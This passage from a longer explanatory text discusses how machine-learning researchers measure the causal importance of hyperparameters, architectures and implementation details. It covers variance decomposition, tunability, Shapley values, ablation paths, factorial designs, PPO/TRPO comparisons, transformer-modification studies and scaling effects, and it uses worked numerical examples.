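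Illari and colleagues accept that there are several conflicting measures but deny that this is a reason to give up degrees of causation. A person with diabetes may want to know how much yesterday's exercise contributed to an episode of low blood sugar. Researchers can separately estimate its effect on the episode's probability, timing and severity, and the person can use whichever estimate helps prevent the next one. Illari and colleagues take no position on the metaphysics, and they agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation can't settle degrees of moral responsibility.

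The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. In the both-needed table, they could agree that retraining without D1 would remove the mechanism and that D1 would not have produced it without A1. They would still disagree about whether to call either fact a degree of causation.

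## How is the importance of hyperparameters measured by variance?

Engineers tuning a neural network want to know which hyperparameters are worth their time. Hyperparameters include architectural choices, such as the number of units in a layer, and optimizer settings, such as the learning rate. *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) proposed ranking them by functional analysis of variance, which splits the variation in performance among single hyperparameters and their combinations. *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape* (Hudson, van den Hoogen and Atzmueller, 2024) calls this probably the most widely used measure of hyperparameter importance. Lewontin's objections apply to it because it yields shares of variance.

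### From sampled runs to shares

Ten hyperparameters with ten settings each make ten billion configurations, too many to train. Hutter and colleagues therefore start with a sample of configurations and fit a random forest to the results. A random forest is an average of many decision trees. Each tree sorts configurations into groups by a series of tests, such as whether the learning rate is above 0.03, and predicts the same performance for every configuration in a group. The forest can then predict the performance of untried configurations.

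The next step is to find the marginal of each setting, which is its average predicted performance over all settings of the other hyperparameters. With trees this calculation is quick, because each box counts in proportion to how much of the remaining space it fills. For two hyperparameters x and y, the marginals split the performance f into four components:

f(x, y) = f₀ + f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₁₂(x, y)

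Here f₀ is the overall average, f₁(x) is the marginal of x minus f₀, f₂(y) is the marginal of y minus f₀, and f₁₂ is the interaction, whatever remains. Squaring each of the last three components and averaging over all configurations gives their variances, which add up to the total:

V = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂

The importance of x is V₁/V. With more hyperparameters, every subset of them has its own component. To find a subset's component, we average over the hyperparameters outside the subset and subtract the components of all its smaller subsets.

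Suppose a team trains an image classifier with two widths and three learning rates, and gets these invented accuracies, in percent:

| | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 70 | 80 | 30 |
| Wide | 80 | 90 | 10 |

The overall average score is 60. Scores average 75, 85 and 20 at the three learning rates, so the learning-rate components are +15, +25 and −40. Both widths average 60, so width's component is zero. A wide network trained at 0.1 scores 10, which is 60 − 40 + 0 − 10, so the interaction in that cell is −10. Averaging the squared components over all six cells gives 816.7 for the learning rate, 0 for width and 50 for the interaction, which total 866.7. The learning rate therefore accounts for 94% of the variance, width for 0% and the interaction for 6%.

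Width still makes a difference in every column. The wide network is 10 points better at each of the two lower learning rates and 20 points worse at the highest, so the effects cancel on average.

Hutter and colleagues tested their method on an algorithm that finds topics in documents, using its results for all 288 combinations of three hyperparameters. A forest fitted to 100 of these gave marginals close to the true ones. Batch size alone accounted for 65% of the variance in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts words. Another 18% came from the interaction between batch size and a hyperparameter that controls how quickly the algorithm forgets earlier batches. This second hyperparameter mattered much more when the batches were small.

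### What the surveys found

Van Rijn and Hutter (2018), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, applied the method to 100 datasets, using 250,195 training runs. They studied three older kinds of classifier: support vector machines, random forests (here as the model being tuned) and AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees. On most datasets, a few hyperparameters accounted for most of the variance. For support vector machines, the most important were gamma, which sets how far each training example's influence reaches, and complexity, which sets the trade-off between a simple model and a close fit. In one version of the support vector machine, the interaction between gamma and complexity accounted for more of the variance than complexity alone.

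They also checked the rankings by searching at random for good configurations while holding one hyperparameter fixed, repeating the search for several fixed values, and averaging the results. Fixing the hyperparameters with large shares hurt performance the most. This is good evidence that the shares help people decide what to tune, which is the task they were designed for.

Results for neural networks are less clear. Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained a network with two hidden layers using all 62,208 combinations of nine hyperparameters, on four datasets and with four seeds each. Because they had every result, they could calculate shares of the variance without a random forest. On the protein structure dataset, the one they discuss in detail, the initial learning rate had the largest share. But the shares of all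 single hyperparameters and pairs were small, because a few combinations of several settings produced enormous errors. Klein and Hutter infer that most of the variance came from interactions among three or more hyperparameters, which they did not calculate.

They then took the best configuration and changed one setting at a time. Doubling its learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 raised the error by only 0.7%. Replacing the activation function in the first layer (the function that each unit applies to its total input) raised it by 40%. The small effect of doubling the learning rate is compatible with its share of the variance, because the experiment included learning rates up to 0.1, 200 times the best one, and the high values raised the error enough to produce that share.

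The learning rate also ranked first in importance on all seven datasets in a study of simulated quantum neural networks, which are quantum circuits with adjustable settings. Moussa, van Rijn and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperparameter Importance of Quantum Neural Networks Across Small Datasets*, tried 1,000 configurations of ten hyperparameters on each dataset. Their learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5, so the same explanation may apply.

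### How the search range changes the shares

If the team with the six classifiers had never tried a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining four accuracies would be 70, 80, 80 and 90. Learning rate and width would each account for 50% of the variance, with no interaction. Including 0.1 attributes nearly all the variance to the learning rate, even though those four networks behave the same.

Hutter and colleagues knew that some users care only about good configurations. For them, they suggested capping the results, so that every configuration worse than some threshold gets the threshold's score. With a threshold of 70%, the two failures in the table count as 70. The shares of the learning rate and width then fall between their values for the full table and for the two lower learning rates, while the interaction's share is larger than in either:

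| Results included | Learning rate | Width | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| All six, with scores below 70 raised to 70 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Only the two lower learning rates | 50% | 50% | 0% |

For CPLEX, a program that solves optimization problems, Hutter and colleagues found that the separate effects of individual hyperparameters added up to 55% of the variance in performance on one set of problems. When they capped performance at the threshold for the best quarter of configurations, so that only improvements beyond it counted, that figure fell to 2%. Most of the original variance came from hyperparameters that were best left at their defaults.

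Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023), in *PED-ANOVA*, object that even with capping, bad configurations are still included in every average, so the shares mainly reflect what separates bad configurations from good ones. They propose leaving the bad ones out and measuring what separates the very best from the merely good, by comparing how often each setting occurs in the two groups. Suppose half of the top 10% of configurations use some technique, and 80% of the top 1% do. The ratios of the frequencies are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for using it and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for not using it. Both differ from 1 by 0.6, and the average squared difference, 0.36, measures the technique's importance (up to a constant that is the same for every hyperparameter).

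They tried this on image classifiers, using a program that predicts the accuracy of configurations nobody has trained. Their twelve hyperparameters include nine architectural ones, the learning rate and weight decay, and a switch for data augmentation. Adding up their published figures by factor gives this table, in which each row divides only the main effects:

| What the analysis measured | Architecture | Optimizer | Augmentation |
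|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all configurations | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| The same, capped at the top 10% | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| What puts a top-10% configuration in the top 1% | 65% | 7% | 28% |

The changes are even larger within the architecture. One choice of operation, which Watanabe and colleagues call Operation 3, has 65% in the first row and 1% in the second, while the width of the network goes from 2% to 74% and then falls to 9% in the third row. Nearly all the best configurations have the same width, so width no longer distinguishes them. Someone who wanted to know whether augmentation matters could quote 0% or 28% from the same data. (And since augmentation can count as a change to the data or to the objective, it isn't obvious which factor should get the 28%.)

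A hyperparameter's share of the variance also depends on the scale used to sample it. Search programs usually sample learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so that a value between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1. On an ordinary scale, the lower interval would make up 9% of the range. Suppose every learning rate in the lower interval gives the accuracies in the middle column of the first table, and every learning rate in the upper interval gives those in the last column. The learning rate then accounts for 94% of the variance and width for about 1% on the logarithmic scale, compared with 79% and 17% on the ordinary scale.

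Van Rijn and Hutter sensibly copied their ranges and scales from an existing tuning program, Auto-sklearn, to keep their own preferences out of the results. But gamma varied by a factor of about 260,000 on a logarithmic scale, and its large share of the variance depends on that range.

The length of a run can change the balance between single effects and interactions. *Quantifying Individual and Joint Module Impact in Modular Optimization Frameworks* (Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues, 2024) analysed 576 variants of an evolutionary search algorithm, each with a different combination of seven components. On problems with five variables, single components accounted for 81% of the variance after 500 trial solutions, but only 40% after 7,500. The share from interactions between pairs of components rose from 13% to 34%, and the share from interactions among three rose from 4% to 18%. The study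 didn't test neural networks, but it shows that interactions that are small early in a process can grow.

### Another dataset

The shares also depend on the data. *Hyperparameter Importance for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains why using decision trees. The maximum depth of a tree matters if the input variables interact, because a tree needs several splits in a row to represent an interaction, but it hardly matters if the variables' effects simply add up.

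Hutter and colleagues found differences of this kind in Auto-WEKA, a system that chooses among many types of classifier and has 768 hyperparameters. The type of classifier was always the most important choice, but its share ranged from 31% to 58% across datasets. Van Rijn and Hutter also found exceptions to their general rankings. In random forests, whether each tree was trained on a random resample of the data usually mattered little, but it was the most important hyperparameter on six datasets.

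Hudson and colleagues went further and altered the data. Their convolutional networks detect damaged bearings from recordings of a machine's vibrations. In earlier work they had trained 12,960 versions on seven datasets and found that the best filter width in the first layer changed with the data. To test whether this was because wide filters cope better with high-frequency noise, they removed the high frequencies from one dataset, and they concluded that noise was not the main reason. An experiment like this can explain why a hyperparameter's effect depends on the data, which a variance share cannot.

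All these studies analyse each dataset separately, so they attribute no share of the variance to the data. One could treat the dataset as another hyperparameter and analyse all the runs together. But if the outcome is accuracy, much of the data's share would probably reflect differences in difficulty between datasets.

### Why the inputs have to be independent

The variances of the components add up to V only if the components are uncorrelated. They are uncorrelated when the hyperparameters vary independently, which Hutter and colleagues ensure by giving every combination of settings equal weight. If wide networks tended to have low learning rates, the variance would contain an extra term, 2Cov(f₁(x), f₂(y)), which can't be attributed to either hyperparameter alone. This term has the same form as the covariance between genes and environment, and it raises the same dispute over how to assign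 credit.

The runs can be spread unevenly. Tuning programs deliberately concentrate on promising configurations, and the forest predicts how the others would perform. But its predictions may be poor for combinations that nobody has tried. In a field where every published network has either D1 with A1 or D0 with A0, a forest would still predict the two missing cells, and the analysis would still produce percentages. Moussa and colleagues tested how well their forests predicted performance, so that they could discard the poor ones before calculating any shares.

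Keeping only good configurations can also make hyperparameters statistically dependent. In the table of accuracies, three configurations score at least 80: the wide network at the two lower learning rates and the narrow one at 0.01. Among these three, width and learning rate are correlated, so their main effects can overlap.

Some combinations of settings don't make sense, because a hyperparameter may exist only under certain settings of another. A fully connected network, for example, has no convolutional filters, so it has no filter width to vary. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) extends the method of Watanabe and colleagues to such hierarchical search spaces. The problem will arise when someone compares whole architectures, because each has its own hyperparameters.

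Giles Hooker proposed a more general decomposition for dependent inputs in 2007. Such a method can define the shares without assuming that all combinations are equally common, but it can't supply results for combinations missing from the data.

### Tunability and Shapley scores

A hyperparameter can have a large variance share even if nobody needs to tune it. Van Rijn and Hutter point out that a hyperparameter would count as important under their method even if the same value worked best on every dataset. This is nearly true of the learning rate in Klein and Hutter's experiment. The best configuration on each of the four datasets used 0.0005, so a team that starts with that value has little reason to try others.

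In 2019 Philipp Probst and colleagues proposed a measure that addresses this problem, called tunability. A hyperparameter's tunability is how much performance improves when it alone is tuned, starting from the default configuration. If the default in the table of accuracies is the narrow network with a learning rate of 0.01, tuning the learning rate gains nothing and tuning the width gains 10 points, even though the variance shares were 94% for the learning rate and 0% for width. If the default learning rate is 0.001 instead, tuning either hyperparameter gains 10 points.

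Tunability is close to Northcott's efficacy, since it compares particular alternatives with a stated baseline. It is useful to an engineer who already has a reasonable default, but less useful for explaining why a network works as it does, because a hyperparameter whose default is already the best value has a tunability of zero, however badly the network would perform with a different value.

Other researchers divide the credit with Shapley values. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (Garouani and Barhrhouj, 2025) describes HyperSHAP, a method from the same year that calculates the importance of hyperparameters within a particular tuning run. The paper's own method, MetaSHAP, is meant to guide tuning before it begins, using more than 9 million earlier results. Given a new dataset, it finds similar ones, fits a model to their results to predict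 performance, and calculates Shapley values for the predictions. It also calculates interactions between pairs of hyperparameters and suggests which range of each hyperparameter to search.

Calculating a Shapley value requires deciding how to treat the hyperparameters that are not yet "switched on". Garouani and Barhrhouj allow either averaging over their settings or holding them at defaults. This choice can change the results a great deal. For example, the wide network with a learning rate of 0.01 scores 90. If the default is the narrow network at 0.001, which scores 70, the learning rate and width contribute 10 points each. If we average over the missing settings instead, the starting point is 60, and the learning rate contributes 27.5 points and the width 2.5.

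Garouani and Barhrhouj criticize functional analysis of variance for assuming an additive model. The criticism is unfair to Hutter and colleagues, whose decomposition includes interactions of every order, but reasonable for studies that report only main effects. They also point out that variance shares don't show whether to raise or lower a hyperparameter, though a plot of the marginals usually would.

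### Measuring a mechanism instead of a score

Nearly all of this work measures variance in a performance score. If the learning rate accounts for a large share of that variance, changing it often changes how well the network does the task, but we can't infer that it changes how the network does the task. The ranking of hyperparameters can even reverse when the measure of performance changes. When Hutter and colleagues analysed the running time of their topic-finding algorithm instead of its perplexity, the batch size's share dropped from 65% to 21%, and the hyperparameter for forgetting came first with 54%.

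Performance can also stay the same when the mechanism differs. The network that compares two numbers digit by digit and the one that only counts digits both score 100% if every pair in the test differs in length. In a collection of such networks the total variance is zero, so every share is zero divided by zero. Van Rijn and Hutter sensibly removed datasets on which performance never varied, since there was no variance to explain, but those might be the most informative cases for someone interested in mechanisms.

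The function f can be any number measurable for each trained network and need not be a performance score. For the number-comparing networks, it could be the accuracy on pairs of equal length, where counting digits doesn't help. This would be a better outcome to measure, but two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. To identify the mechanism, the researchers would have to keep the trained weights and test the internal steps, for instance by altering the part of the network that seems to represent the number of digits and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

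The measurement would also need to mean the same thing in every configuration. A score for how one type of layer behaves can't be compared across architectures if some of them lack that layer. Because seeds can lead to different mechanisms, each configuration would need several runs, and its outcome would be the fraction of networks that compare digits. Averaging an internal measurement over those runs could suggest a half-formed mechanism that none of the networks has.

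Networks that fail to learn the task are harder to handle. If researchers count them as lacking the mechanism, the learning rate will get a large share of the variance in mechanisms because some of its values ruin training, just as it does for accuracy. If researchers leave these networks out, the remaining configurations may not form a complete grid, in which case the hyperparameters are no longer independent. It would be safer to vary the settings only within a range where all the networks learn the task, and to include different datasets and objectives among the settings. The shares would still describe only that range, so researchers should also publish the outcome for each configuration.

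## What can removing one component at a time show?

Few teams have the compute to train a whole grid of configurations. Instead, machine-learning researchers typically take the finished configuration, remove or replace one component, train again and report how far the score falls. They call this an ablation.

Researchers also use "ablation" for a different experiment, in which they switch off part of a trained network and test whether it can still do the task. This shows what the trained network relies on, but not what training would have produced without that part. Suppose a network compares numbers digit by digit using its third layer. Deleting that layer ruins the comparison, but a network built without a third layer might have learned the same procedure in its second. Some components, such as a schedule for lowering the learning rate, also leave nothing in the finished network to delete.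 Researchers have to retrain to learn what caused a mechanism, so "ablation" here always means removing a component and retraining.

### One change against one baseline

A careful ablation, repeated over enough seeds, establishes the effect of one change against one baseline with everything else unchanged. Northcott calls this effect efficacy. The ablation is good causal evidence because the experimenter made the change, but it covers only two cells of the table.

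The two small tables show what can be missed in the other cells. D1 with A1 is the full configuration, and D0 with A0 is the empty one.

| Change | Both-needed | Either-suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Remove D1 or A1 from the full configuration | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Add D1 or A1 to the empty configuration | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

When a mechanism needs both the data and the architecture, a team that only removes components will find that each is essential. When either one is enough, the team will find that neither matters, and if it then drops both, the mechanism disappears. A team that only adds components will wrongly conclude that neither factor does anything when both are needed.

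Removing each component from the full configuration and adding each to the empty one covers all four possible combinations when there are two components, but only 22 of 1,024 when there are ten.

### Walking from one configuration to another

Automatic tuning programs often change dozens of settings at once, which makes it hard for developers to tell which changes mattered. Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, proposed a procedure for finding out. It starts from the default configuration and tries each change separately. It keeps the one that gives the best performance, tries each remaining change from there, and continues until it reaches the tuned configuration. The sequence of configurations is called an ablation path. If 25 settings differ, the procedure tests at most 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 configurations, while there are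 about 33.5 million possible combinations.

They applied it to programs that solve logic, optimization and planning problems, rather than to neural networks. For the logic solver, one of the 21 settings changed by tuning accounted for 99.92% of the improvement. That figure depends heavily on how they measured performance. They averaged running times, and counted any run that failed to finish within 300 seconds as 3,000 seconds. The default configuration was slightly faster than the tuned one on the median problem, so the improvement attributed to that setting came from the hard problems.

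The credit each change receives can also depend on the direction of the path. On one set of planning problems, tuning cut the average time from 29.4 seconds to 2.1. Going from the default to the tuned configuration, the first two changes produced 86% of the improvement, and two others, made near the end, produced about 5%. In the opposite direction, those other two were the most important, and Fawcett and Hoos credit them with 88% of the improvement. The two pairs therefore largely substitute for each other, which is why their shares add up to 174%. Within the second pair, one setting has no effect until the other takes certain values. A procedure that tests one change at a time can easily miss such a pair, because neither change helps much by itself.

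Even the sign of an effect can depend on the order in which changes are made. On another set of planning problems, changing a setting called "weight mutex in relaxed plan" in the default configuration raised the average time from about 30 seconds to 71. Making the same change after four others lowered it from 1.31 seconds to 1.07. Averaging a change's effect over all possible orders, as the Shapley value does, would require testing every combination of changes.

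### Retuning

Suppose a team tests an old and a new architecture at two learning rates and gets these invented scores:

| | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 80 | 60 |
| New architecture | 70 | 85 |

If the team had tuned the learning rate for the old architecture, they would have chosen 0.001, and the new architecture would have scored 10 points lower than the old one. When each architecture uses its best learning rate, the new one scores 5 points higher. The same problem inflates the effects that ablations measure. If the finished configuration is the new architecture at 0.01, restoring the old architecture lowers the score by 25 points, but retuning the learning rate recovers 20 of them.

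Comparing two architectures without retuning correctly shows the effect of swapping the architecture and changing nothing else. It is unfair only as a test of which architecture is better, because one of them runs at settings chosen for the other.

How well each optimizer is tuned can change the result of a comparison. Earlier papers had reported that several new optimizers trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that a widely used AdamW baseline had a poorly chosen learning rate. Tuning that one number made AdamW up to twice as fast on a network with 100 million weights. Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

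Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers separately and measured how many tokens AdamW would need to match each one's final loss. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. To find good settings, they changed one hyperparameter at a time and kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, until no further change helped. This was a reasonable way to save computing time, but because it changes one thing at a time, as ablation does, it can miss an improvement that requires changing two hyperparameters together.

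### Why interactions are expensive to detect

Small differences between training runs can also come from the seed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initial weights and hyperparameter choice all markedly affect benchmark results. They recommend repeating comparisons while varying these factors, but acknowledge that doing so fully takes too much computation to be practical.

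Interactions make the problem worse. Suppose we train n networks in each cell of a two-by-two table, and the scores within a cell have standard deviation σ. For the main effect of the data, we compare the average of the 2n networks trained on D1 with the average of the 2n trained on D0. Each average has variance σ²/2n, so their difference has variance σ²/n, and its standard error (the typical size of the error from chance) is

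σ/√n

For the interaction, we subtract the effect of the data under A0 from their effect under A1. This involves all four cell averages. Each has variance σ²/n, so the result has variance 4σ²/n and standard error

2σ/√n

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice the main effect's. If the interaction is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the main effect takes sixteen times as many runs.

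Suppose σ is 5 points, and D1 raises the score by 6.25 points under A1 and 3.75 under A0. The main effect is then 5 points and the interaction is 2.5. We need about 32 networks for an 80% chance of detecting the main effect at the usual 5% significance level, and about 512 for the same chance of detecting the interaction.

Interactions are much easier to detect in the both-needed and either-suffices tables. Each table has an interaction of size 1 and main effects of ½, so with equal noise in every cell, the interaction is as easy to detect as the main effects. A team can easily miss a moderate interaction, though, and then report it as absent. Douglas Wahlsten gave geneticists the same warning in *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990). He added that transforming the data to make an interaction smaller can hide a relationship that is useful to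 know about.

### Factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of settings, so four components that can each be on or off require sixteen configurations. With one run per configuration, every run helps to estimate every main effect, because each estimate compares the eight runs that have a component with the eight that do not. Removing the components one at a time would take 40 runs, eight for each of five configurations, to measure each effect as precisely, and would give no information about interactions.

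A fractional factorial design saves money by testing only a carefully chosen part of the grid. Here are four of the eight combinations of data, architecture and optimizer, in a case where the mechanism needs D1 and A1 and the optimizer makes no difference:

| Data | Architecture | Optimizer | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | A0 | O1 | 0 |
| D1 | A0 | O0 | 0 |
| D0 | A1 | O0 | 0 |
| D1 | A1 | O1 | 1 |

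Each setting appears twice, so the design is balanced. But half the networks with O1 have the mechanism and none of those with O0 do, so the optimizer appears to have a main effect of ½, the same as data and architecture. This design can't distinguish the optimizer's main effect from the interaction between data and architecture. Statisticians accept this when they have good reason to assume that interactions are small, an assumption Lewontin would not make. Running the other four combinations would show that it was a mistake to attribute the effect to the optimizer.

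### How much of PPO's success was due to PPO?

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, used factorial designs to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In reinforcement learning, a network learns to choose actions that earn more reward. Both algorithms are meant to keep any single update from changing the network's choices too much. TRPO limits the average difference between the old and new probabilities of actions. PPO clips its objective, so that raising a good action's probability by more than about 20% doesn't increase the objective further.

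The standard PPO program contained nine details besides clipping that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards. Engstrom and colleagues tested four of them in all sixteen combinations, using five seeds and a separate search for the best learning rate for each combination. Three of the four markedly affected the reward, although many researchers had credited PPO's better results to clipping.

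They then crossed the choice of algorithm with the presence of the details, training at least 80 networks per cell to control simulated bodies. The average rewards were:

| Task | TRPO, no details | PPO, no details | TRPO with details | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

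They concluded that the details contributed more to the final reward than the choice between PPO and TRPO. The averages support this on all three tasks, but the share of PPO's gain that came from the details depends on the order of the changes. We can go from plain TRPO to PPO with details by adding the details first or by switching the algorithm first:

| Task | Total gain | Share from details, added first | Share from details, added last |
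|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | 52% | 111% |
| Hopper | 470 | 90% | 79% |
| Humanoid | 220 | 202% | 60% |

A share exceeds 100% when changing the algorithm lowers the reward. On Humanoid, PPO did better than TRPO when both lacked the implementation details, and worse when both had them. Engstrom and colleagues summarized the algorithm's effect by its largest absolute value, 224 points, which hides this reversal.

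We can estimate the uncertainty of each interaction by combining the published 95% intervals for the four averages. The interaction on Humanoid is −312, give or take about 60, so it is clearly real for the programs compared. On Hopper it is −52, give or take about 220, so even 80 networks per cell were too few to show whether the details and the algorithm interacted there.

The comparison was also not perfectly balanced, which may explain some of TRPO's advantage on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of implementation details for TRPO but used the standard ones for PPO, and they gave TRPO an additional detail that doesn't apply to PPO.

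The details affected how training proceeded as well as the reward. Without them, the difference between successive versions of the PPO network tended to grow throughout training, whereas with them it peaked halfway and then fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the lesson of such studies as "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

### Modifying the transformer

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer, mostly one at a time, against a baseline with 223 million weights. They repeated the first eighth of training five times to measure variation between seeds. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were small, made the network larger or slower, or came from the codebase the researchers were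 using.

They kept the hyperparameters fixed for nearly all the variants, arguing that a useful change shouldn't depend on them. They also argued that if hyperparameters were the problem, a few variants should have done well by luck. But the settings came from an established recipe for the ordinary transformer rather than a random draw, so any variant that needed different ones was at a disadvantage.

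Narang and colleagues tried 25 alternative settings for one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved it, lowering its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. Poor tuning is therefore a less likely explanation for that variant's result, although the successful settings cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removed much of what made it different.

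In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer variants at 1.2 billion weights, again without retuning. They measured average accuracy on twelve tests, which had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across three baseline runs with different seeds. Six variants beat the baseline by more than twice that amount, but with 19 comparisons some differences of this size are likely to arise by chance. Two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained after they corrected for this.

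The evidence for HybridNorm is weaker than the correction suggests, because it comes from one run, and three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs. A test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. HybridNorm also failed to train at 3 billion weights with each of three seeds. Softpick had three runs at the smaller size and trained successfully at 3 billion weights.

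Two of the other changes illustrate what single ablations leave out. Selective Attention lets the network give less weight to distracting tokens, and QK-Norm rescales the vectors that a transformer compares to decide which tokens to draw on. The average accuracies were:

| Network size | Neither | Selective Attention | QK-Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion weights | 48.3% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 48.5% |
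| 3 billion weights | 49.9% | 51.0% | 51.3% | 51.1% |

The larger network with both changes did no better than with QK-Norm alone, as in the either-suffices table. If the gains added up, it would have scored about 52.4%. But nearly all these figures come from single runs, and the differences at the smaller size are close to the noise.

How much a change appears to matter can also depend on the outcome measured. A variant called Sigmoid Attention had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 percentage points lower on the tests.

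### Effects that depend on scale

Researchers usually run ablations on small or short training runs and hope that the results hold for large ones. In reinforcement learning for language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to check this by fitting a curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computing time, R is the fraction of attempts that solve a test problem, and R₀ is the starting value of R. A is the upper limit that R approaches as computing time increases. C_mid is the computing time needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

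An invented example shows why the ceiling matters. With R₀ = 0 and B = 1, suppose one recipe has a ceiling of 0.5 and reaches half of it in 1,000 hours, while another has a ceiling of 0.6 but takes 4,000 hours to get halfway. The first recipe leads by 0.40 to 0.30 after 4,000 hours but trails by 0.50 to 0.58 after 100,000, so a researcher relying on a short ablation would choose the worse recipe for a long run.

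Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) to test components in both a plain recipe and a full one. They first changed one component of a baseline at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Many common choices, such as how to normalize rewards, mainly affected how quickly performance rose. Others changed the ceiling on performance. For example, calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

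This last result is hard to assign to any of the four factors. The system used separate programs to generate answers and to update the weights, and the two programs calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. The objective contains the ratio of these probabilities, so small rounding errors distorted training. The extra precision might have mattered much less with an objective that didn't use this ratio.

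The ceilings are extrapolations, but some evidence supports them. For the combined recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

The advantage of a new optimizer can also shrink as networks grow. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the best speedups over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at about 100 million weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The ranking of optimizers also depended on the amount of data. Muon was best with a moderate amount of data for the network's size, but others did better with at least eight times the usually recommended amount.

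Other improvements may become more valuable with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 published evaluations to estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gain in efficiency depends on scale, so developers with more computing power have benefited more than smaller ones.

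Suppose the loss of an old architecture falls in proportion to C^(−0.05) as computing power C grows, and the loss of a new one in proportion to C^(−0.055), with C = 1 set at the point where their losses are equal. To match the new architecture's loss at C, the old one needs C^1.1, or C^0.1 times as much computing power. The new architecture is therefore twice as efficient at C = 1,000 and about eight times as efficient at C = 1 billion. An improvement that multiplied efficiency by the same number at every scale would leave the exponent unchanged.

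*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the reconstructed gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with computing power. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The other is a better split of computing power between larger networks and more data. The estimated rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is the baseline.

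*Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered changing exponents and judged their effect negligible, because allowing for them did not improve the fit to published results and the estimated changes were very small. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because newer algorithms usually came with more computing power, which makes the two hard to separate in published results. Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects. Scaling experiments that vary architecture and computing power separately are more informative, but the 88% still relies on extrapolating their results to the much larger training runs of 2023.

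## Why do some networks learn a hierarchical rule of grammar?

To turn the statement "The dog does bite" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb *does* to the front. Many statements contain more than one auxiliary, so the speaker needs a rule for choosing which one to move. Researchers have trained thousands of small networks on this task to see which rule the networks learn. At different times, they have credited the result to the architecture, the length of training, the objective and the data.

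### The test

Here are two statements and the questions that two possible rules produce:

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The dog does bite the cats that do sleep. | Does the dog bite the cats that do sleep? | Does the dog bite the cats that do sleep? |
| The dog that doesn't bark does bite. | Doesn't the dog that bark does bite? | Does the dog that doesn't bark bite? |

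The rule in the middle column depends only on word order. The rule in the last column is hierarchical, because applying it requires grouping "the dog that doesn't bark" as the subject and then finding the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb, *bite*. Both rules work for the first statement, but only the hierarchical one works for the second.

Half of the 100,000 examples in the usual training set are questions, all formed from statements like the first or simpler ones. In the other half, the network only has to copy a statement, and some of those statements are like the second. Researchers then ask the trained network to turn statements like the second into questions, and usually check only the first word. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that follows word order scores 0%. Since both rules fit the training questions perfectly, the score shows the network's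 inductive bias.

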